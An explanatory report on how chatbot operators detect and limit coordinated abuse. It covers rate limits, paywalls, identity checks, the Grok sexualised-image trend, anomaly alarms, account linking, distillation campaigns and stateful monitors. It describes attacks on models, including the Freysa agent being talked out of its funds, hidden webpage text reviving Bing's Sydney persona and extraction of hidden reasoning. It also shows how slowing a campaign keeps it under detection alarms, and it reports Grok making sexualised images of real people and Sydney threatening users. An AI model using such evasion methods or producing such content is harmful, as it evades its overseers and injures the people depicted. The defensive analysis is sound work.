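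The company running a chatbot knows how an account has behaved before. Anthropic may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules. Suppose 1 in 10 of these users' messages is abusive, and a filter catches 99% of abuse but wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages. Then 69% of the messages it flags are abusive. If the same filter were applied to everyone in the earlier example, only 0.2% of flagged messages would be abusive. However, someone who opens a new account starts with a clean record.

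## Do usage limits, payment and identity checks stop groups?

Usage limits, payment and identity checks make it harder for one person to pose as many people. They do much less against a crowd of real people, who already have accounts and need to send only a message or two each. In January 2026 X made Grok's image editing a paid feature after users had used it to produce millions of sexualised pictures. The number of public pictures fell, but subscribers could carry on, and everyone else could still use Grok's own website.

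### The arithmetic of a rate limit

Many services enforce a rate limit with a method called a token bucket. Each account has an imaginary bucket that starts full, with *b* tokens. Each request uses up one token, which is unrelated to the pieces of words, also called tokens, that a model reads. The software adds *r* tokens an hour, up to the maximum of *b*. When the bucket is empty, the user has to wait.

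In a time *t*, an account can therefore send at most *b* + *rt* requests. With *b* = 40 and *r* = 20 an hour, it can send at most 40 + 20 × 24 = 520 in a day. A person can ask 40 questions at once without noticing the limit, but a program that sends requests continuously soon slows to 20 an hour.

A group with twice as many accounts can send twice as many requests. At 520 requests per account per day, 5,000 accounts could send 2.6 million a day. If each request independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, a single account has about a 5% chance of at least one success that day, while the 5,000 accounts together can expect 260.

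The real barrier is the cost of an account. To send *N* requests, a group needs *N*/(*b* + *rt*) accounts, so if each costs *a*, the attack costs *aN*/(*b* + *rt*). The table shows the cost of sending a million requests at two monthly account prices: the $3 that Selvam and colleagues estimated for a phone-verified account and the $8 that X charges for a basic subscription.

| Time taken | Accounts needed | Cost at $3 each | Cost at $8 each |
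|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,924 | $5,772 | $15,392 |
| 1 week | 295 | $885 | $2,360 |
| 30 days | 70 | $210 | $560 |

A patient group pays very little as long as its accounts survive the month. Closing abusive accounts quickly therefore raises the group's costs more than a somewhat smaller usage allowance would, and it doesn't slow down honest users.

An operator can also deduct more tokens for suspicious requests. If a message that the input filter flags uses ten tokens instead of one, an attacker whose tries are all flagged gets 52 a day instead of 520. If the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, an honest user's messages use only 1.045 tokens on average. The higher deduction wouldn't help against requests that look harmless, such as asking Grok to repeat a profile.

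None of these limits stops a crowd of real people. If 5,000 forum members send three messages each, none of them pays anything extra or comes near the usage limit. Some account networks also send only a few requests from each account.

### What to count

A service can count requests by something other than the account. Each choice has its own way round and its own innocent victims.

| Limit applies to | How a group gets more | Honest users it can affect |
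|---|---|---|
| Account | Opens or buys accounts | Heavy users |
| Internet address | Rents addresses from a proxy service | Students, office workers and mobile customers who share an address |
| Device | Resets devices or imitates them in software | Families and library users, and people who block tracking |
| Payment method | Uses prepaid or stolen cards | People who have no card or can't afford to pay |

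Operators usually combine several of these measures, so a group has to pay for an account, an address and a device each time. But someone else pays if the group steals access, as Storm-2139 allegedly did with the keys of Microsoft's business customers.

A group can't get past a cap on all users' combined risky requests, such as edits to photographs of strangers, by opening more accounts. However, a hostile group could use up the whole allowance and leave nothing for anyone else.

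### Bing Chat's five turns

Microsoft capped the length of Bing Chat conversations in 2023 for a different reason. It had opened the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, to a limited group of users on 7 February. Within days, users had extracted its hidden instructions and its codename, Sydney. In long conversations the chatbot threatened people, and during a two-hour chat it told a New York Times reporter that it loved him.

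On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five turns (a message and its reply) and total use to 50 turns a day. The company said that long sessions could confuse the model and make it answer in an unintended tone. Starting a new conversation cleared the context.

The cap works against gradual persuasion, which needs many turns. It does little against a jailbreak that fits in one message, because a user with 50 turns a day could start ten conversations and try again in each. Some people brought back the Sydney persona with special prompts, and one website did it with hidden text that the chatbot read from the page.

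The cap also ended ordinary conversations before people had finished, and many users called the chatbot useless. Microsoft gradually raised the limits to 30 turns a conversation and 300 a day. It had also changed the system prompt and made the chatbot end conversations about its feelings, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the cap.

### Freysa and the rising price of a try

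In a November 2024 contest, anyone could pay to send a message to Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to give it away. A person who persuaded Freysa to hand over the pot could keep the money. The first message cost $10, and each message, whoever sent it, raised the price of the next by 0.78%, up to a maximum of $4,500. Seventy percent of every fee went into the pot.

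The first 481 messages failed. The sender of the 482nd won about $47,000 by convincing the agent that its function for sending money was meant for receiving it. Under the fee rule, a message cost 10 × 1.0078^*n* dollars after *n* earlier messages, so the winning message cost about $420.

A try is worth buying if its chance of success is greater than the price divided by the prize. For the last message, that ratio was $420/$47,000, or about 0.9%. It hardly changed as the price rose, because 70% of the fees went into the prize. Once the price *c* is well above $10, the fees so far total roughly *c*/0.0078, which makes the prize about 90*c*. A try is therefore worth buying for a player who expects a 1.1% chance of winning, whether the price is $50 or $4,000. Later players could also read the earlier failures, which may have improved their chances.

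An ordinary chatbot's fees don't increase the reward for breaking it. If a forbidden answer is worth $1,000 to a group and one try in 1,000 succeeds, the group loses money on average at any fee above $1 a try. But the operator rarely knows what an answer is worth to an attacker, and an honest user would have to pay the same fee to ask for a recipe. A crowd can also split the fees. About 195 people took part in the contest, and under the fee rule they paid about $53,000 in total, or roughly $270 each on average.

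### How undressing people became a trend on X

Grok provided a much larger test of whether payment stops groups. In August 2025 xAI introduced a mode for adult content on Grok's website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European research group AI Forensics. On X, users could tag Grok under someone else's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Requests to remove people's clothes increased throughout December. The image tools on X were free at first, with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

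The trend took off on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. He had asked Grok for the picture and replied "perfect", according to *Grok stories*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts by Masnick and Bode. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. In the next nine it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, The New York Times).

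A daily limit couldn't prevent this, because so many people took part. No one needed a jailbreak either. AI Forensics collected 50,000 requests from the last week of December and found that simple, direct wording worked. In its sample, 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to other people's posts, so edited pictures appeared under the originals, where onlookers could see both the result and the words that produced it.

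*Grok'd*, an analysis by CIR, a research organisation that investigates online abuse, examined 1,625 requests from a single hour on 7 January. More than half contained similar or repeated language. CIR read the requests aimed at men as a sign of coordinated harassment, but people copying what they had just seen would produce the same repetition. There is no good evidence of a central plan. Whether users manipulated Grok at all is also debatable. X's rules prohibited such pictures, but the chatbot made them on request and the company's owner had joined in.

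### How many pictures?

The social media researcher Genevieve Oh examined 24 hours of Grok's posts in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 161,000 a day.

Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, or 41%, were sexualised pictures of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign and research group, estimated that there were about three million sexualised images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classified a random sample of 20,000 images with AI assistance and judged 12,995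 of them (65%) sexualised. CCDH then applied that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million images.

The estimates are closer than they look, because CCDH covered 11 days rather than The Times's nine, included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Per day, The Times's figure is 200,000 and CCDH's is about 273,000. None of the three estimates counts only pictures made without consent, because no one can tell from an image whether the person in it agreed.

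CCDH's figure for children is less certain. It found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. Even if every image was classified correctly, sampling error means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is an estimate rather than a minimum, and CCDH's definition was broader than the legal one in many countries. Even the 101 images in the sample are a grave failure, whatever the true total.

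### From a paywall to a block

On 3 January Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Overnight on 8–9 January, Grok's account on X began telling non-subscribers that image generation and editing were limited to paying users. Access cost $8 a month, according to 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit*.

The paywall covered only one way of editing images with Grok. CNN (2026) found that anyone could still use an "edit image" button on X, and that Grok's website and app remained free. The website didn't require a login, and a CIR employee used it to alter a childhood photograph of themselves to show them in a bikini.

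On 14 January, X announced in a statement quoted by DW that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also kept the paywall, which it said would make abusers easier to hold to account, the Ukrainian news site Babel reported.

The new rules worked better on the public account than elsewhere. Conger and colleagues found Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Between 14 and 16 January, nine Reuters reporters sent Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. Months later, WIRED found explicit fake pictures of famous women among the public creations of Grok's image generator, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous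 Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

X also blocked users from generating pictures of real people in underwear or swimwear in places where this was illegal. The block depends on where the user appears to be, and a virtual private network (VPN) can make a connection appear to come from another country. CIR found one heavy user whose account was apparently in the United States but had connected through the Russian version of X's app. More importantly, the block can't protect a woman in a country that bans these images from a user in a country that doesn't ban them.

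Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok completely on 12 January. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced its changes. This suggests that a national block can pressure an operator, though several other governments were also pressuring X at the time.

### Did payment reduce the abuse or only identify the abusers?

Requiring payment almost certainly reduced the number of Grok images on X. Conger and colleagues report that the number fell significantly after the restriction. AI Forensics found that verified users, who are mostly subscribers, made 22% of Grok's images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards.

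If everyone else stopped and subscribers carried on as before, output would fall by 78%, from Oh's figure of 6,700 images an hour to about 1,500. The Gentle Light, an obscure news-summary site, attributes the same figure to Oh for the period after the paywall. The site is weak evidence and the match may be luck, but it is consistent with the fee stopping casual users and hardly affecting those who already paid.

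A separate change affected what Grok would draw. About half of the images in AI Forensics' December sample showed people in minimal clothing, but by 13–14 January the share had fallen below 10%. Subscribers had no obvious reason to want such pictures so much less often than other users, so xAI had probably started blocking by content before it announced the rule. If total output fell by 78% and the revealing share by four-fifths, the number of revealing images fell to about 4% of its original level. The paywall and the block would then have contributed about equally to the fall on X.

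These figures cover only public posts. Some people who met the paywall probably moved to the free website or app, where outsiders couldn't count their pictures, so total abuse fell less than abuse on X. The fall on X still mattered to victims, because a picture posted under a woman's own photograph humiliates her in front of people she knows. But the paywall did little to reduce private harm, because people could still make pictures for free elsewhere.

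The case for identifying users is weaker. CIR argues that billing details make abusers traceable and their return after a ban harder, although X accepts some payments in cryptocurrency. But many abusers weren't hiding. Of the 20 most prolific accounts CIR found, only six had joined in 2025, and it could find at least a rough location for 16. Refuge, a British charity that supports victims of domestic abuse, accepted that payment might slightly reduce the volume of abuse and make users easier to trace, but said this was little comfort when so few cases of intimate image abuse end in conviction.

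xAI has published some figures on enforcement. In a lawsuit quoted by Masnick and Bode, it says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children, which led to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, though arrests can take months and several reports may concern one person. The figures don't separate subscribers from other users, so they can't show that payment helped.

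Identifying users also helps only if the company passes on what it knows. Masnick and Bode also describe a separate lawsuit against xAI, which alleges that a man used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images of his stepdaughter. According to the suit, xAI reported the original photograph to the clearing house but did not respond when investigators asked for the generated images and the user's internet address.

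### A user in court, and the company before regulators

xAI filed its own suit in July 2026, against a 67-year-old man from South Carolina. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* reports the company's allegation that he used two accounts to sexualise photographs of adults and children between 8 December and 18 February. Grok refused many times, according to the complaint, and he kept rewording his requests. South Carolina's attorney general had announced his arrest in March.

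xAI wants him to pay damages and to cover its costs if his victims sue it. That threat might deter people who have money and expect to be found, but it is unlikely to deter an anonymous crowd, and xAI can't realistically sue thousands of people. The alleged conduct continued for more than five weeks after the paywall was introduced. It included repeated attempts after refusals, which a limit on flagged requests could have cut short.

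Regulators have concentrated on the company. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In October it said it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had complied with the law. Ofcom couldn't investigate the creation of images on Grok's separate website, because British law didn't fully cover chatbots. The company still agreed to restrict pictures of real people there, and later stopped users with British internet addresses from generating or viewing pornography.

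The European Commission announced its own investigation on 26 January and had not reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle argues that X should have examined Grok in the risk assessments that EU law requires of very large platforms. X had published three annual reports without assessing Grok. AI Forensics notes that X did discuss generative AI in general, so the company knew about this kind of risk but didn't connect it to its own chatbot.

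An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Vergnolle doubts that new rules will achieve much if regulators don't enforce the existing ones. But the ban makes the system's supplier responsible, which suits the trend of thousands of users each making a few pictures.

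### Identity checks and vetted access in 2026

A card payment identifies the cardholder, who may not be the person using the chatbot. Some operators now ask for identity documents. According to heise online's *AI access only with verification*, OpenAI began requiring organisations that wanted new models through its API to have a representative show an official identity document.

OpenAI also gives vetted security specialists access to abilities it restricts for everyone else. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual applicants must show a government ID and pass checks like those a bank makes on new customers. They also need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device that proves the account holder is the one signing in. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to comply. Those without a key keep ordinary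 access to ChatGPT.

Identity checks lead an operator to trust some accounts more than others, which makes those accounts worth stealing. The physical key helps protect them because it is harder to steal than a password, but it doesn't stop a vetted member from misusing the model or relaying answers to friends. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for organisations and security practitioners, says that vetting is not expected to prevent all misuse and works alongside other safeguards.

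A document check can be very effective against an account network. If an operator accepts each document for only one account, 5,000 accounts require 5,000 willing people or 5,000 stolen or forged identities. Bans also last longer, because a banned person can't simply sign up again. The check achieves much less against a real crowd, because its members all have documents. Some of them may still behave better under their own names.

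Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to check some Claude users' identities. Persona holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data. The check appears to apply only in certain circumstances. Anthropic has not said what share of users will face it, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

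### What the checks cost other people

Some people won't ask a chatbot about an illness, a debt or a violent partner if a company can connect the question to their passport, whatever it promises to do with the data. An outside verifier keeps identity documents separate from conversations, but it also stores many people's documents in one place, where a single breach could expose them all. ID Tech Wire reports that a US government watchdog has warned about this concentration of data with suppliers.

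Requiring payment excludes people by income. An $8 monthly subscription comes to $96 a year, which is a small sum for a committed harasser in a rich country but a large one for a student in a poor country. OpenAI's vetted access adds the price of a hardware key. People without a bank card or a current identity document may be unable to join even if they can afford it.

Honest researchers also lose access. Much of the evidence about Grok came from outsiders who collected its posts or tested it with ordinary accounts. A company that knows who these researchers are can shut them out more easily, and X has already sued one of the groups involved, CCDH, in 2023 over research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. Vetting people by profession does little to help amateur researchers.

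An operator can reduce these drawbacks by leaving ordinary questions open to anyone and asking for identification only for tools that could do serious harm. Approved researchers could use pseudonymous accounts, with an independent body holding their names, to test a chatbot without revealing themselves to its operator. Identity checks are the wrong response to sexualised edits of strangers' photographs, because such edits have hardly any legitimate use. X could have blocked them for everyone on the first day without knowing who was asking.

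## How can an operator tell that an attack is coordinated?

An operator can often recognise a crowd by a sudden rise in flagged replies, and a careless account network by the payment cards, internet addresses or wording that its accounts share. A patient group that varies all of these is much harder to find. In July 2026 OpenAI uncovered a campaign involving more than 15,000 users of its models. On the two busiest days, the users OpenAI counted averaged only about four requests each.

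### Alarms for sudden rises

Suppose a chatbot's filters flag an average of 20 replies an hour. If flagged replies occur independently, the hourly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here about 4.47. An alarm set four standard deviations above the mean, at 20 + 4 × 4.47 = 37.9, sounds when the count reaches 38.

Chance alone would set off the alarm about once in 4,600 hours, or twice a year. A crowd would set it off quickly. If 5,000 people each sent a message in the same hour and the filters flagged 1% of the replies, the count would rise by 50, from about 20 to about 70.

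Real traffic varies more than the Poisson formula assumes. People use chatbots more at some times of day, and thousands may ask about the same news story at once. The operator should compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, and will probably need a higher threshold than the formula suggests.

A group can stay under the alarm by working slowly. Suppose it adds *a* flagged replies an hour to a normal average of λ. After *T* hours it has added *aT* replies, while the normal total has a standard deviation of √(λ*T*). The extra replies reach four standard deviations when *aT* = 4√(λ*T*), which gives

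*T* = 16λ/*a*².

With λ = 20, the times are as follows.

| Extra flagged replies an hour | Time to reach four standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 18 | 1 hour |
| 5 | 13 hours |
| 1 | 13 days |
| 0.5 | 53 days |

A group that halves its pace takes four times as long to detect. An operator can look for slow campaigns in weekly or monthly totals, but over 53 days the normal average will change for other reasons, such as a new model or the start of a school term. The alarm counts only the replies that the filters flag, so politely worded slander may never affect it.

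Counting questions separately for each target makes the alarm more sensitive. Twelve questions in ten minutes about whether a mayor sold a park would hardly change a large chatbot's total, but they would stand out if people normally asked about that mayor once a week. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) used a similar rule on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, recording a coordinated episode whenever a minimum number of accounts acted on the same post or comment within a set number of minutes.

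In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, 98.33% of episodes lasted less than a day. This is poor evidence that coordination is usually brief, because their detection rule covered only bursts that came soon after a post or comment appeared. They also point out that fan communities and grassroots campaigns can look the same as manipulation.

### Linking accounts by what they share

To find an account network, an operator can look for accounts with the same payment card, internet address, device or other feature. Most shared features mean little, so it helps to weight them by rarity. If *n* of *N* accounts have a feature, two accounts that share it receive a score of

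ln(*N*/*n*).

If two accounts are unrelated, the chance that the second shares a given feature of the first is about *n*/*N*, where *n* is the number of accounts with that feature and *N* is the total number of accounts. The smaller this chance, the less plausible a coincidence is. The table uses invented figures for a chatbot with a million accounts.

| Shared feature | Accounts that have it | Score |
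|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 5 | 12.2 |
| Internet address | 20,000 | 3.9 |
| Browser version | 400,000 | 0.9 |

The operator adds up the scores for each pair of accounts and links the pairs whose total passes a threshold. Adding the scores treats the features as independent, but some are related, such as a phone model and the browser that comes with it. The software should avoid counting those twice.

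Suppose two networks of 100 accounts each use this invented chatbot, and every account has the common browser version. The first network pays with 20 cards, each shared by five accounts. Two accounts on the same card score 13.1. The second network has a separate card for every account, but all of them connect through the address that 20,000 accounts share. Any two of its accounts score 4.8, and so do any two of the about 7,900 innocent users, perhaps students at a large university, who share that address and browser.

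| Threshold | First network | Second network | Innocent users linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Found, in groups of five | Found | About 7,900 at the shared address, and families who share a card |
| 10 | Found, in groups of five | Missed | Families who share a card |
| 14 | Missed | Missed | Families who share a card and a home address |

At the lowest threshold, the operator links 79 innocent people for every account in the second network. At the highest, it finds neither network but still links some families. Five relatives who share a card and a home internet address that nobody else uses would score 24.4, more than either network. Their accounts do belong together, so the operator also has to look at what linked accounts do. A hundred accounts making the same unusual request are a cause for concern, unlike five people asking for recipes and help with homework.

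A threshold matters less when the accounts are crude. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) used text alone to link accounts on X that posted mostly in Chinese but appeared among posts that X had classified as Japanese. They counted a wording as coordinated if at least four accounts had posted it and at least one had posted it four times or more. They counted an account as coordinated if such wordings made up at least half of its posts.

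This rule classified 734,173 accounts as coordinated, or 68.9% of those examined. The result was similar when the required share of repeated posts was 30% (72.1% of accounts) or 70% (66.8%) instead of half, because most accounts posted either almost entirely repeated text or hardly any of it. X had suspended 96.79% of the coordinated accounts, compared with 22.0% of a sample of the others. This difference supports the method but doesn't measure its accuracy, because X doesn't publish its reasons for suspensions and may have relied on the same repetition.

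Exact matching can easily miss copied posts. In the study, the most common wording appeared in about 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of them matched exactly before Ichikawa and colleagues removed emoji, links, spaces and invisible characters.

### Campaigns to copy a model

The people behind the best-documented account networks wanted to copy a chatbot's abilities, not embarrass its operator. They used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies legitimately distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but a rival can also distill a model without permission by collecting its answers through thousands of accounts.

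Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services, which resell access through the services' own accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those from unrelated customers.

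Several signals showed that the accounts were working together. The accounts that Anthropic linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing. The subject matter was also unusually narrow. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Such a prompt would be unremarkable from one customer, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as a single operation because it used several types of account and several routes to Claude.

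By September Anthropic had found further campaigns, which it attributed to seven Chinese companies in all (Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026)). The largest, by Alibaba, allegedly produced over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The campaign's software added the same instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic could treat the accounts as one coordinated effort because they shared this instruction. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

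The number of accounts involved is less certain. CyberScoop cites an earlier Anthropic estimate that the Alibaba campaign used 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks. The September report describes a first set of nearly 5,000 accounts, and more than 3,500 in use when activity peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day. The figures may cover different periods or be based on different definitions of the network.

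The campaigns also differed greatly in how heavily they used each account. The table includes the July campaign against OpenAI, and its last column comes from dividing the published totals.

| Campaign, as attributed by the company attacked | Accounts | Requests | Period | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 860 |
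| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |
| July campaign against OpenAI | Over 4,000 | About 16,000 | 2 days | About 2 |

An account that sends 860 requests a day may be noticeable by itself, but plenty of ordinary users send two or six. Moonshot's requests were also genuine questions from its own customers. It allegedly passed them to Claude and displayed the answers to customers who believed they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. A limit on each account's use would not expose a network like this, so the operator has to compare accounts.

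### Bans, replacements and other responses

Closing accounts one at a time did little in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, because other accounts replaced the banned ones within hours, according to Just Security. The first Alibaba accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections through home internet addresses. After Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second set. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies used the same proxy services. Accounts with the same controller may therefore serve different customers with different aims.

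Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a set of accounts so that it can act against all of them together, but the copying continues while investigators work out how large the network is. If investigators are less sure, Anthropic can require users to verify their identity and ban those who don't. In the invented example, the operator could require verification from the 8,000 accounts at the shared address instead of banning them, but 7,900 innocent people would have to show an identity document to expose 100 accounts.

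Other measures work without finding the network. Claude now gives a summary of its internal reasoning instead of the full text, which makes its answers less useful as training material for anyone who collects them. No account check would stop a company from buying answers that someone else has collected. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from intermediaries that had recorded their customers' conversations with Claude.

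### How OpenAI's case unfolded

OpenAI disclosed its own case on 30 September 2026. Its models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the company hides this text partly because competitors could train on it. OpenAI says in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that people manipulated its models into revealing the hidden text, without breaking its encryption or accessing stored conversations.

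The earliest activity in the distillation attack on OpenAI dates from 1 July and was low in volume. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI recorded about 16,000 requests of the same type from more than 4,000 users. It says it had completely stopped the campaign by 28 July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) says the number of suspicious users had climbed to 15,000 by then. But The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* says OpenAI found this larger cluster of users, who had sent related prompts, through further investigation. The increase may therefore be due to a wider search rather than new accounts joining.

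An alarm for sudden rises in activity could easily have caught the requests of 24 and 25 July, but by then the campaign had been running for more than three weeks. It is unclear whether OpenAI noticed the first requests at the time or found them later in its records.

OpenAI banned or restricted accounts, tightened its sign-up checks, expanded its monitoring of related networks and worked with outside providers whose services had carried some of the traffic. It also fixed a flaw that let someone use one conversation to recover hidden reasoning from another. Not every attempt had worked, and OpenAI gave no success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

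The technical repairs may have mattered more than the bans. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes automated tests in which attempts to recover hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If real attackers had the same success rates, 16,000 attempts would succeed about 8,640 times against the older model and 32 times against the newer one, however many accounts they used.

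### How strong is the evidence about who did it?

Detecting a network is easier than proving who runs it. Anthropic said in February that its grounds for attribution included matching internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It said that data from requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published plans. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the matches or look for other explanations.

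OpenAI published less. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot and said it was unclear whether everyone involved was working for the same group. Johnson found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and the company declined to say more "for security reasons". OpenAI also did not say how many of the accounts it connected to Moonshot. Moonshot had denied in July creating its Kimi K3 model through distillation.

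In its September report, Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of recovering hidden reasoning by carrying material from one session into another. This gives OpenAI's claim some support, but the companies exchange information, so their conclusions may not be independent. Independent researchers showed that the technical weakness was real. According to Tom's Hardware, they tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July, when OpenAI says the suspicious activity began. Nothing suggests that OpenAI confused the researchers with the campaign, but the timing shows that people with very different aims can send similar requests in the same week.

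The US government has repeated the accusations. A White House memo in April described campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The agencies said the companies had been systematically extracting material from American models since 2024, Exame reported. Anthropic's list includes five of the six. The agencies advised operators to improve detection, change how their models respond to suspected copying and share intelligence, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

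China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations the next day, saying that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) had made a similar point in May. Whether distillation is legitimate in general is a separate question from whether these companies used false identities to do it. There is strong published evidence that large account networks existed, but identifying who ordered the work depends much more on trusting the American companies, which compete with those they accuse.

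An operator can protect its chatbot without knowing who is behind an attack. If 4,000 accounts send the same unusual request, the operator can block that request regardless of who is paying for the accounts. It needs better evidence before it publicly names a company or a country as responsible.

### What carries over to trolling

Copying a model takes a great many answers, so attackers have to keep coming back, which gave Anthropic weeks or months to collect evidence. But someone who wants an embarrassing screenshot may need only one reply. Instructions for using Tay's repetition function were on 4chan five minutes after someone discovered it. A 27-day investigation would be useless against such an attack, except for finding accounts that might return.

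Linking accounts by their payment cards and addresses is also much less helpful against a crowd. The members have their own cards, devices and homes, and many have used the same account innocently for years. The method would correctly find that they are separate people. It would work better against one troll with 50 accounts, or against a business that sells automated abuse.

Similar wording and shared targets carry over best to chatbots. The operator could look for many accounts that send the same instruction, or that suddenly ask a chatbot to repeat profiles, as X users did with Grok in August 2026. But, as with the January 2026 picture trend on X, similar wording alone would not show that the users had planned anything together.

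Sometimes a user reveals the coordination. OpenAI's report on malicious uses of its models describes a ChatGPT user who called the social media accounts they operated a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with criticism or trolling. OpenAI judged that this user and related ones were probably acting in the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, but could not establish exactly who they worked for. These users wanted ChatGPT to write material for use elsewhere. A crowd that only wants to make a chatbot swear has no reason to tell it about their plans.

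### Reading a user's messages together

A series of messages can be harmful even if each one looks innocent. Operators look for such cases through cross-conversation monitoring, which means searching for misuse across many conversations or accounts, not within one message. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a stateful monitor, one that remembers what a user has sent before. It works in four steps:

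1. A small classifier scores each message for harm.
2. The software stores up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring messages, however long ago the user sent them.
3. When a new message arrives, a language model reads the stored messages together and judges whether the user is harmful.
4. If the answer is yes, the chatbot refuses the user's later requests.

A simpler monitor that reads only the most recent messages loses the early ones. Storing the most suspicious messages avoids this and requires only one extra check by the language model.

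The researchers simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier messages. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

| Model making the judgement | AUC on single messages | AUC on a user's stored messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier, after extra training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
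| Llama 3, a larger general model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

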